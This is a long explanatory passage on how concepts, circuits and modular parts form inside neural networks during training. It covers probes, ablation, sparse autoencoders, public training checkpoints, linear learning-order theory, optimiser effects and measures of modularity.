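# How concepts and modular parts form inside neural networks during training

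## What forms inside a network while it trains

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a prediction. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on, usually after a simple operation such as setting negative values to zero. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations. In a finished model, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

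Training starts from random weights. The network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and a formula, the loss, scores how wrong they are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a little the other way:

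new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. This procedure is called gradient descent, and each round is called a step. Training a large language model takes a hundred thousand steps or more. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a particular step.

Trained networks contain internal signals that track properties such as whether a noun is plural, and parts with recognisable functions such as copying earlier text, even though the training procedure has no explicit rules for grammar or brackets. Researchers want to know where these signals and parts come from, and whether regularities in the training data, or those a network has already learned, predict which parts form, when they form and how separate they are.

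### The inside of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input, often thousands of numbers long. This list is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, write the consequence as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

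h(ℓ) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(0) is the token's starting list and each other term is what one attention or MLP layer added. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can take one out and see what changes.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes three shorter lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and brings a weighted average of the values to that position. When a head gives most of the weight to one token, people say it "attends" to that token. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the list into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function and compresses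 the result.

### One example: matching brackets

In a string of brackets such as ( [ { } ] ), each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, so after ( [ { the only legal closing bracket is }. Reading left to right, the depth, or number of open brackets, is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. This small task is enough to show the differences between five terms that people often confuse.

A *concept* is a property of the input that holds across many examples and that a network may represent. "Two brackets are open" and "the innermost open bracket is square" are both concepts. They are facts about the text whether or not any network has learned them. As Barez and colleagues point out, a concept need not have a human name, since a network may sort its inputs by a recurring property that people have no word for.

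A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that responds to one property of the input. If each extra open bracket pushed the residual stream a bit further in the same direction, that direction would be a feature for bracket depth. A single neuron, one of the numbers in a layer, is simpler to study but often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so their directions overlap. This is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for patterns that also influence what the model does. The looser definition is more useful for studying training, because a pattern may well exist before the rest of the network uses it.

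A *component* is a part of the network's architecture, such as one attention head or one MLP layer. Components exist at step 0, before the network has learned anything.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. In 2021, Yao and colleagues wrote a circuit by hand that matches brackets, which none of its components can do alone. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes how it works. The attention head in the first layer attends equally to all tokens so far, counting +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, so its output at position t is the nesting depth divided by t. After ( [ { } the output is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4, or 2/4. The first MLP layer turns this number into a distinct code for "depth 2". The head in the second layer then finds the latest opening bracket with the same code, which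 is [, so the next closing bracket must be ].

Training may produce something different from the circuit Yao designed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer trained on ordinary text, with two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. They removed each head in turn, collected the tokens whose prediction suffered most, and sorted those tokens by type of pattern. Their "brackets" category covered anything that opens and must later close, including quotation marks and pairs like "neither … nor". For one second-layer head, 98% of the tokens fit this category. A first-layer head supported it, but the automatic sorting put only 23% of the supporting head's tokens under brackets. Checking by hand, the researchers found that the sorting had missed some brackets, but much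 of the remainder involved other word patterns.

A *module* is a group of units, weights or directions that work together, as in a circuit, but also work largely independently of the rest of the network. This independence is a matter of degree. The bracket heads in this model are plausibly a circuit, but they make a poor module because the supporting head has other work, and removing it would damage predictions that have nothing to do with brackets.

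### Probes, ablation and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a concept out of a network's activations. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. Their probe could already read nesting depth well by step 5,000 of a 500,000-step run. A good probe score shows that the activations contain the information, whether or not the network uses it.

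With *ablation*, a researcher goes further, removing or replacing a part's output and measuring how much worse the model performs. When Sharma and colleagues erased the depth directions from the residual stream, accuracy on distant bracket pairs in harder versions of the task did not drop. When they blocked the second-layer head from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when they blocked a random link. The model may still use depth, since another of their experiments suggests that it helps steer where that head attends. Ablation can also miss a part that matters if the network has another way to reach the same answer.

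Probes and ablations need a researcher who already has a concept or a part in mind. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs neither. It is a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its own training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original list of activations, ĥ the reconstruction and z the list of feature strengths. The first term rewards accuracy and the second, with weight λ, rewards using few features at once. People then look at the inputs that activate each feature most and try to name the concept. There is a snag for anyone studying development. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point to work in which SAEs gave plausible-looking features on networks with random weights, before any training. Some of what an SAE finds, then, may be structure in the input text that the network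 merely passes along. A feature at step 10,000 is weak evidence of learning unless a researcher has also looked at step 0.

### Why study training at all

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of research. Behavioural analysis studies what a model can do and where it fails. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the finished model computes its output. Developmental interpretability studies how those computations arise and change during training.

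One reason to study how a network develops is that someone who sees only the final weights can mistake a leftover from early training for a working part. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class of picture, and researchers once thought they were a promising way to interpret a network. Later work found that these neurons hurt performance and then, as Biderman and colleagues recount, that they were left over from early training.

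A component's function can change during training, and a function can move from one component to another. In the model that Wang and colleagues studied, the supporting bracket head had a different function at step 8,500, completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation" from their first pieces. By step 50,000, those words were no longer among the tokens it affected most. Another first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases like "years ago" early in training, but by the end a second-layer head with no visible earlier role in the task was making this prediction instead.

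If a part forms before the ability it supports shows in a model's behaviour, someone monitoring the network's internals could predict the ability. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe language models in which attention patterns that follow grammatical structure appeared before scores on a grammar test improved. But they concede that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers work out the finished mechanism and devise a way to measure it before going back through the saved checkpoints. Finding a precursor this way is much easier than using one to predict an ability that hasn't appeared yet.

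Some researchers in this area have more ambitious goals than others. Barez and colleagues describe developmental interpretability, in the narrow sense, as mainly trying to explain scientifically, and preferably mathematically, how structure emerges. Biderman and colleagues want to be able to do three practical things, each harder than the last: predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene while a run is going wrong, and design training so that it reliably produces the properties people want.

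### The public checkpoints

This research requires saved checkpoints, but most developers publish only the final weights or release no weights at all. The standard exception is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of 16 models from the research group EleutherAI with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (individual weights). Eight were trained on a public text collection and eight on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each group of eight, every model was trained on the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Because the data order is public, researchers can look up which text a model was trained on between two checkpoints, or restart training with altered text. The Pythia team restarted training with most masculine pronouns changed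 to feminine ones for the last 7% or 21% of training, and the models' measured gender bias fell.

The OLMo models, from the research institute Ai2, are newer and saw far more text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second generation, released with its training data and code. With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published every stage and checkpoint of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The checkpoints cover the later phases of training, labeled midtraining and long context on Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* page, so researchers can also study what happens to a part of the network after the main run.

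The spacing between saved checkpoints limits what researchers can learn about how a structure forms. After step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Induction heads, a kind of attention head that continues repeated text, formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first described them. If they formed at the same point in Pythia, that would be between steps 1,200 and 2,400, and only the step 2,000 checkpoint falls in that range. It could show that something had changed, but little about the order in which the parts formed.

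Many studies sample checkpoints even less often, because each checkpoint they study takes computing time. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints, with none between steps 1,000 and 3,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several model families at intervals of roughly 20 billion tokens. That spacing is reasonable for abilities that build up slowly, but too wide to follow a change that is over within three billion tokens. *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* partly fills the gap for Ai2's 1-billion-parameter model, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps. However, these checkpoints come from a rerun, and training on large clusters is not perfectly repeatable, so they show the early training of a model that is very similar to the official one but not identical.

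### Three questions that need separate answers

Whether the data determines what forms inside a network is at least three questions, and people often cite evidence on one as if it settled the others.

*Do the concepts in the data predict the order of learning?* For example, if round brackets are far more common than curly ones in the training text, does the network learn to close round ones first? To find out, a researcher needs a measure of the data, such as frequency, and a formation time for each ability, which is the training step at which its score first crosses a set threshold. This question is the easiest of the three to study because it doesn't require looking inside the network.

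Knowing exactly when a network learns each concept wouldn't show which concepts get separate parts, since two concepts learned thousands of steps apart can end up in the same head. The bracket model gives some reason to doubt that a person's list of concepts would predict this either. Wang and colleagues found one head for symbols such as parentheses and another for verbal pairs like "neither … nor", though a person might well have grouped both under "close what you opened". The head for verbal pairs also handled the full stops in abbreviations like "N.A.S.A.", which hardly anyone would have put in the same group.

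*Do concepts already learned predict parts that form later?* In the same model, three first-layer heads all began by predicting common short sequences. Two ended up attending to the previous token, and the third became the supporting bracket head. At least at that level of description, their early behavior didn't predict their later roles. This is only one small model, and other measurements might have distinguished the heads sooner.

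An early concept could come before a later part in every training run without helping to build it, since both might depend on the same regularity in the text. To find out whether the concept helps, researchers can keep it from forming during training and see whether the part still forms. They have done something close to this for the grammatical attention patterns, and suppressing the patterns delayed the grammatical ability.

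## How structure in the data sets the order in which concepts are learned

Researchers understand learning order best in deep linear networks, which are simple enough that the whole training run can be solved exactly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this solution to explain why children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish. Simulated neural networks had already been shown to learn in the same order. The solution explains why, and gives a formula for when the network learns each distinction.

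### A network with an exact solution

The network takes an item x, such as a canary, and predicts its properties y, such as whether it can fly. It has two layers of weights with nothing nonlinear between them, so its prediction is W₂W₁x. Since the product of two matrices is another matrix, the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it does change how the network learns.

When the loss is squared error and the learning rate is small, the weights respond to averages over the whole dataset:

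τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σyx − W₂W₁Σx)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σyx − W₂W₁Σx)W₁ᵀ

Here t counts passes through the data, and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Σyx is a table of how strongly each property correlates with each input, and Σx is the same kind of table for pairs of inputs. These two tables are the only aspects of the data that affect training. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and equally strong, so Σx is the identity matrix and drops out.

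A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits Σyx into a sum of modes:

Σyx = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a pattern over the items, v, with a pattern over the properties, u. Its singular value, s, measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the data. If the weights line up with these modes, as small random weights roughly do early in training, each mode grows independently of the others. Let a be the strength that one mode has reached in the network, and suppose each layer supplies an equal share, √a. Each share then grows at the rate √a(s − a)/τ, which gives

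τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth starts slowly because a is on the right-hand side: each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor, and at first both are tiny. Growth then speeds up, and it stops when a reaches s. From a starting value a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

A mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1). With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.01, modes with s = 4, 2 and 1 reach that point at about t = 0.75, 1.32 and 2.30. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned at different times.

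| Time | s = 4 | s = 2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 4% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 22% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 67% | 17% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 94% | 36% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In a network with a single layer of weights, each mode instead follows s(1 − exp(−t/τ)), apart from a small term for the starting value, so every mode reaches half strength at about t = 0.69τ, whatever its s. The same data produce a clear order in one network and almost none in the other, so the data alone can't determine the order.

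### How a category tree becomes an order

A slightly extended version of an example from Saxe and colleagues shows where the singular values come from. The items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own (the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals).

This table has four modes, whose strengths s are given here up to a common scale factor. The strongest, with s = √7 ≈ 2.65, represents what all living things share. The next, with s = √3 ≈ 1.73, separates animals from plants. The last two, each with s = 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. The animal–plant mode is stronger than these two because more properties distinguish the groups it separates. Moving and having roots both distinguish animals from plants, and each of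 the four individual properties occurs in only one group. Only flying and swimming distinguish the canary from the salmon.

To show that this holds more generally, Saxe and colleagues generated data from a family tree. Each property passes down the tree from the root, with a small chance of changing on every branch, so items with a recent common ancestor resemble each other. The modes of such data follow the branches, and broader distinctions have larger singular values, so the deep network learns them first.

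A category's breadth affects when it is learned only because broader categories usually have a larger s. If categories in the middle of the tree differ sharply from each other, their modes can be the strongest, in which case the network learns "bird" before "animal". Saxe and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why people name things fastest at this middle level.

Learning in this order also causes temporary mistakes. When the network in the small example has learned the first two modes but not the third, its score for "salmon can fly" is 0.5, because it treats the salmon as an average animal. Learning the third mode brings the score back to zero. The score therefore rises and falls across checkpoints even though the training data never changes. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones.

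A category can also be too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose a dataset has Nₒ items and N_f properties, and a category consists of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f properties. Each of those properties occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

and show that the network learns nothing about the category unless C is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, just enough to learn. In this simple setting, then, a number computed from the data predicts whether a concept forms as well as when.

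The theory doesn't predict which neurons will hold a concept. Each mode gets its own direction in the middle layer's activations, but the equations don't determine which direction, so two networks could learn the same modes at the same times and spread them over their neurons quite differently.

The exact solution assumes linear units, whitened inputs and small initial weights. Real text is far from whitened, because some words are far more common than others and words occur together in uneven ways. The small initial weights produce the long waits, and the half-strength time shrinks to zero as a₀ approaches s/2.

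### Moving from saddle to saddle

These curves have flat stretches because training passes near saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss would fall if the weights moved in the right direction. The two-layer network has a saddle where all the weights are zero. Training from small weights starts near this saddle, moves away slowly and then learns the strongest mode. Once learned, that mode no longer contributes to the gradient, and the weights for the next mode are still tiny, so the network is near another saddle. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

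*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the idea beyond linear networks. It starts from the fact that a wide network can copy a narrow one. If a network with one neuron has reached its best solution, adding neurons with zero weights leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero. The best solutions of smaller networks therefore remain stopping points in larger ones, usually as saddles. Weights that make a wide network act like a narrow one also tend to stay that way. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical. Training from small weights passes close to these narrow solutions and effectively adds one or a few units at a time. A unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that an image network slides across a picture) or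 an attention head.

Zhang and colleagues find that networks learn in sequence for two different reasons. In a linear network, the strongest mode grows in all the neurons at once, and the data determine the order. In a simplified attention layer, the heads grow at different rates because their random starting weights differ. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first reaches 1 at t = 49, when the second is still just under 0.02. The ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 50, so the heads become active one at a time.

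Simulations support the distinction. When Zhang and colleagues made all the modes equally strong, the linear network lost every plateau except the first. The attention model still learned in stages, though its plateaus got shorter. Adding heads also shortened them, because the starting values were then closer together. Adding neurons to the linear network made little difference. Seeing separate heads form one after another is therefore weak evidence that the data contain a matching sequence of concepts.

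The mathematical account of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture. They also give cases where the account fails. Networks with the S-shaped activation function tanh at first behave like linear networks but then probably don't follow a path between saddles, and networks with large random initial weights generally skip the plateaus.

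### Deeper networks and harder targets

A theory from 2026 covers the first plateau in deep nonlinear networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, consider networks with smooth activation functions whose first r layers start with weights of size ε, while later layers start at ordinary size. They prove that the time to leave the first saddle scales as

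- 1/Γ if r = 1
- log(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2
- ε^−(r−2)/Γ if r is 3 or more

where Γ is the strength of the overall linear correlation between inputs and target. Making the weights ten times smaller, from 0.1 to 0.01, doubles the wait when r = 2 and makes it a hundred times longer when r = 4. Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. After fixing a constant from one measurement, they predicted escape times for other targets and starting scales closely.

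This result is weaker than the linear one in that the theory assumes a network with a single output, so Σyx has only one row and therefore one mode. If the target contains several features, they leave the saddle together, in proportions that the data and the target fix in advance. The features can also partly cancel in Γ, which measuring each feature separately would miss. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated two equally strong features so that they increasingly opposed each other, the wait grew, although neither feature had become weaker.

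Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study networks that use the common activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They prove that in the best direction for leaving the first saddle, the deeper layers are close to having a single mode. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so at least twice as large in the sixteenth layer. This resembles how learning starts in linear networks, but the proof covers only the escape from the first saddle.

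All these results depend on the target being correlated with simple patterns in the input, and some targets have no such correlation. Suppose every input is +1 or −1 and the target is the product x₁x₂x₃. Knowing one or two of the three inputs does not help you predict the product, so early gradients contain almost no signal for training to amplify. A network can therefore learn such a concept late even though it is simple to represent. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) shows that a handful of neurons can represent products like this once the relevant inputs are known, but a network learning from noisy gradients may need a far more varied set of initial neurons to discover which inputs matter.

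At least in theory, learning one concept can make a later one much easier to learn. Abbe, Boix Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, describe a target by its "leap", which is roughly the largest number of new inputs the network must combine at once, given those it has already found. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, but the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of only 1, because x₁ is easy to find and helps the network find x₂, which then helps it find x₃. They conjecture that with d inputs, learning takes about d^max(leap, 2) steps, and they prove a version for certain two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, that would be on the order of 10,000 steps for the sum and a million for the product.

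### Concept signal in image generators

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tested the link between data and learning speed in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They defined a concept's signal as

σ = |∂G(z)/∂z|

where z is the value of the concept and G is the process that turns concepts into an image. In other words, the signal is how much the picture changes when the concept changes.

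Park and colleagues trained a model to draw small images of circles that were either red or blue and either large or small. They trained it on 2,048 images of each of three combinations and held out small blue circles. They then measured how many training steps the model needed to draw small blue circles with 80% accuracy. The model learned colour faster when red and blue were more different, and size faster when the two sizes were more different. Frequency can't explain this result, because the three training combinations had the same number of images.

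The stronger concept also affected the model's mistakes during training. When size had the stronger signal, a model asked for a small blue circle at first produced images closer to small red circles. It had the size right but had not yet separated colour from its training examples. Park and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with three concepts and with CelebA, a dataset of face photographs.

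This fits the linear theory, since a concept that changes more of the picture accounts for more of the squared error. But the experiment leaves open what to measure in language, where counting changed pixels has no obvious equivalent. Changing a noun from singular to plural alters very little text, though it may affect the verb much later in the sentence. Formation time also depends on how researchers test for the concept. Park and colleagues could get the model to draw the right image by adjusting its internal signals directly, well before an ordinary request worked.

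### Simple statistics first

For natural images and text, the best evidence on learning order is about general statistics of the data more than named concepts. The distributional simplicity bias is the hypothesis that networks first learn to use low-order statistics of their data, then more complicated ones. In images, the average brightness of each pixel is a first-order statistic, and the way pairs of pixels vary together is second-order. In text, the equivalents are the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams) and of adjacent pairs (bigrams).

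In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images to test whether networks learn simple statistics before complex ones. For example, they might adjust the first- and second-order statistics of a truck photograph to match those of bird photographs. After about 1,000 training steps, one image classifier, ConvNeXt, labelled over 40% of such images as the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% expected by chance. Later in training this share fell, often to below chance. Early in training, the classifiers also did well on artificial images that had the right simple statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier on images with only first-order statistics than on images with second-order ones.

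For language, Belrose and colleagues generated text from unigram and bigram frequencies and measured how well the Pythia models predicted it at each checkpoint. Loss on the unigram text consistently reached its first low point before loss on the bigram text did. Both low points came between steps 64 and 256, within the first 0.2% of training. Loss on both then rose until about step 1,000, as the models came to rely on patterns that this artificial text lacked. After that it fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer a passage's statistics from its earlier tokens. Different random seeds gave nearly the same curves.

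Models learn the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs, and the consistency of this order across seeds makes it one of the firmer findings about learning order in real language models. But the finding is quite coarse. It is little help in predicting whether a model will learn to track plural nouns before open brackets, since both can involve tokens that are far apart.

### Sudden gains and a smooth loss

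The loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, even if the network learns in steps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) offers an explanation. It treats a network's knowledge as a long list of separate skills, each of which the network either has or lacks. Some skills help on a large share of tokens, but most help on very few, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

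Suppose the kth skill on the list matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. After the network has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is the sum over the remaining skills, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. If α = 1, the first skill accounts for 61% of the removable loss and the tenth for only 0.6%, so the total loss hardly changes even if the network learns the tenth skill in an instant. Thousands of such drops, spread out over training, look like a smooth curve. In the linear network, many S-shaped curves with different singular values can also add up to a smooth decline.

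A smooth total loss doesn't show that the model is right, because gradual learning would also produce one. To tell the difference, researchers have to split the loss by type of example. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues that did this and found sudden gains in particular skills, even though the overall curve was smooth. The claim that more useful skills are learned first works if skills are independent and equally difficult, but it is harder to defend in general. A product of three inputs is harder to discover than a single input, however often it helps, and some skills become easier once the network has learned others.

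### When the optimiser changes the order

The linear theory assumes gradient descent, but most large models use other optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates. Belrose and colleagues found their pattern in image networks trained with both ordinary gradient descent and AdamW, a popular alternative. Muon, a newer optimiser used for DeepSeek-V4, is a harder test because it removes the differences that set the order of learning in the linear theory.

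Muon treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a sum of modes and sets all their singular values to approximately 1 before updating the weights. Gradient descent learns stronger modes faster because their gradients are larger, and Muon removes that advantage. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) describe a linear network trained with a simplified version of Muon, without momentum or random batches. All modes in this network grow at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish first.

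Under the simplified rule, every mode in the earlier example follows a(t) = (√a₀ + t/2)² until it reaches its own s. With a₀ = 0.01, the modes with s = 4, 2 and 1 finish at t = 3.8, 2.6 and 1.8. The order is the reverse of the earlier one, although the data and the network are the same.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained a nonlinear classifier on images of handwritten digits, each with one added bright pixel whose position also revealed the answer. With ordinary gradient descent, the network relied mostly on the digit's shape for much longer than with Muon, which led it to use the pixel earlier and eventually give the pixel more influence than the digit. Gradient descent wasn't always better, though. When the researchers made the pixel bright enough to be the stronger feature, the network trained with gradient descent learned to use it first.

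Another of their experiments suggests that the optimiser affects which parts a network forms as well as the order in which it learns. They used a task from earlier work on gated networks, where different inputs take different pathways. Seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output shared a middle layer, and the underlying problem was the same for every pairing. The network was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. Ordinary gradient descent found a shared solution that worked on the other 35, and its middle layer used about four modes. The simplified version of Muon fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the rest, and its middle layer used many more modes.

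Random batches may bring the original order back. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, point out that real training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. Without noise, Muon removes information about gradient size, so gradients of 1 and 2 produce the same update. With random noise that has a standard deviation of 10, the gradient of 1 comes out positive about 54% of the time and the gradient of 2 about 58%. The average update then depends on gradient size again, and is nearly twice as large for the second gradient.

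For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, Jacobs and Burkholz derive the average behaviour

da/dt = √a(s − a)

in a rescaled unit of time. In the running example, the half-strength times become about 0.83, 1.15 and 1.56. The strongest mode is first again, but the weakest takes only about twice as long, compared with three times as long under gradient descent. More layers widen the gaps.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Dragutinović and colleagues used random batches in both the digit and the pairing experiments and still saw Muon's drawbacks, so some batch noise is evidently not always enough to prevent them. But Jacobs and Burkholz found that smaller batches gave simpler weights in transformers, as measured by effective rank, which counts the modes a matrix substantially uses. In an image transformer, the effective rank of the matrices that determine where heads attend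 was about 42% higher at the largest batch size than at the smallest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised total effective rank by only 0.6%. Both results were measured on the finished weights, so they don't show the order in which either model learned its concepts.

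## How a network's parts are found and how separate they are

The theory of learning order can predict when a network learns a concept, but not where in the network the concept ends up. To study that, researchers need to define a part and find the parts that fit the definition. Attention heads and layers are easy to list, but a head may do several jobs or share a job with other heads, so researchers have tried to find parts in the trained weights and activations. Four of their methods use quite different definitions of a part.

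| Method | What counts as a part | What the method needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph clustering | Neurons with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest | The weights | A grouping of the neurons and a score |
| Weight masks | The weights that one task needs | The model and examples of the task | A decision to keep or remove each weight |
| Subspace decomposition | Directions in the activations that one function depends on | Activations and examples of two functions | A set of directions for each function and a remainder |
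| Parameter decomposition | A simple piece of the weights that matters on only some inputs | The model and ordinary text or images | A list of pieces and the inputs on which each matters |

### Clustering the connections

Clustering treats the network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and each weight is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value, so −3 and 3 count the same. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) uses a score called the normalised cut, or n-cut, to measure how well the neurons split into k groups:

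n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X. A neuron's degree is the total strength of all its edges, and vol(X) is the sum of the degrees of the neurons in X. Each fraction is 0 if no edges leave the group and 1 if all of them do, so a lower score means the groups are more separate.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs could have one path from x₁ through h₁ to y₁ and another from x₂ through h₂ to y₂. Every edge on these paths has strength 3, and an extra edge of strength 1 joins x₁ to h₂. If each path is a group, only the extra edge connects the groups. The degrees are 4, 6 and 3 in the first group and 3, 7 and 3 in the second, so both volumes are 13 and the n-cut is 1/13 + 1/13, or about 0.15. Swapping the two hidden neurons between the groups would cut edges with a total strength of 12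 and raise the n-cut to about 1.86, close to the maximum of 2.

A real network has too many possible groupings to try them all, so the researchers used spectral clustering. This method places each neuron at a point in space using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge strengths. Strongly connected neurons tend to end up near each other, and a standard algorithm then groups nearby points.

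The researchers trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, then pruned 90% of the weights while training continued. They split each network into four groups of neurons and compared its n-cut with those of 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, which keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement. A network with a lower n-cut than all 320 copies is more modular, by this measure, than about 99.7% of comparable random networks.

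How often this happened depended on the dataset. All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, were more modular than all their shuffled copies. The same was true of seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all their shuffled copies. With dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, the counts were ten for Fashion-MNIST, ten for handwritten digits and nine for CIFAR-10.

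The effect was also small. The n-cut can range from 0 to 4 when there are four groups. The Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout averaged 1.88, compared with 1.99 for their shuffled copies and between 2.3 and 2.45 for untrained networks. The researchers describe their trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The researchers trained networks on random pixels with random labels to see whether the training procedure alone produces clusters. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and before pruning their n-cut was no lower than that of untrained networks. Pruning lowered it, but only to the level of the shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels. After pruning, all ten had a lower n-cut than their shuffled copies, and their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as on Fashion-MNIST.

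Networks can therefore become more clustered by memorising random labels. Because these labels contain no concept that holds across examples, a low n-cut is poor evidence that a network has become organised around the concepts in its data. Two later papers supersede this one, so its figures are best treated as early results. But any score computed only from connection strengths would have the same limitation, because it contains no information about what each group does.

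### Learning which weights a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that grouping neurons can also miss real divisions, because two functions can use the same neurons but different weights. Their method therefore looks for the individual weights that a chosen function needs.

It takes a trained network, freezes its weights and gives each weight an adjustable number lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + exp(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9. A second round of training, on examples of the chosen function only, adjusts these numbers to minimise

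task loss + α(l₁ + l₂ + …)

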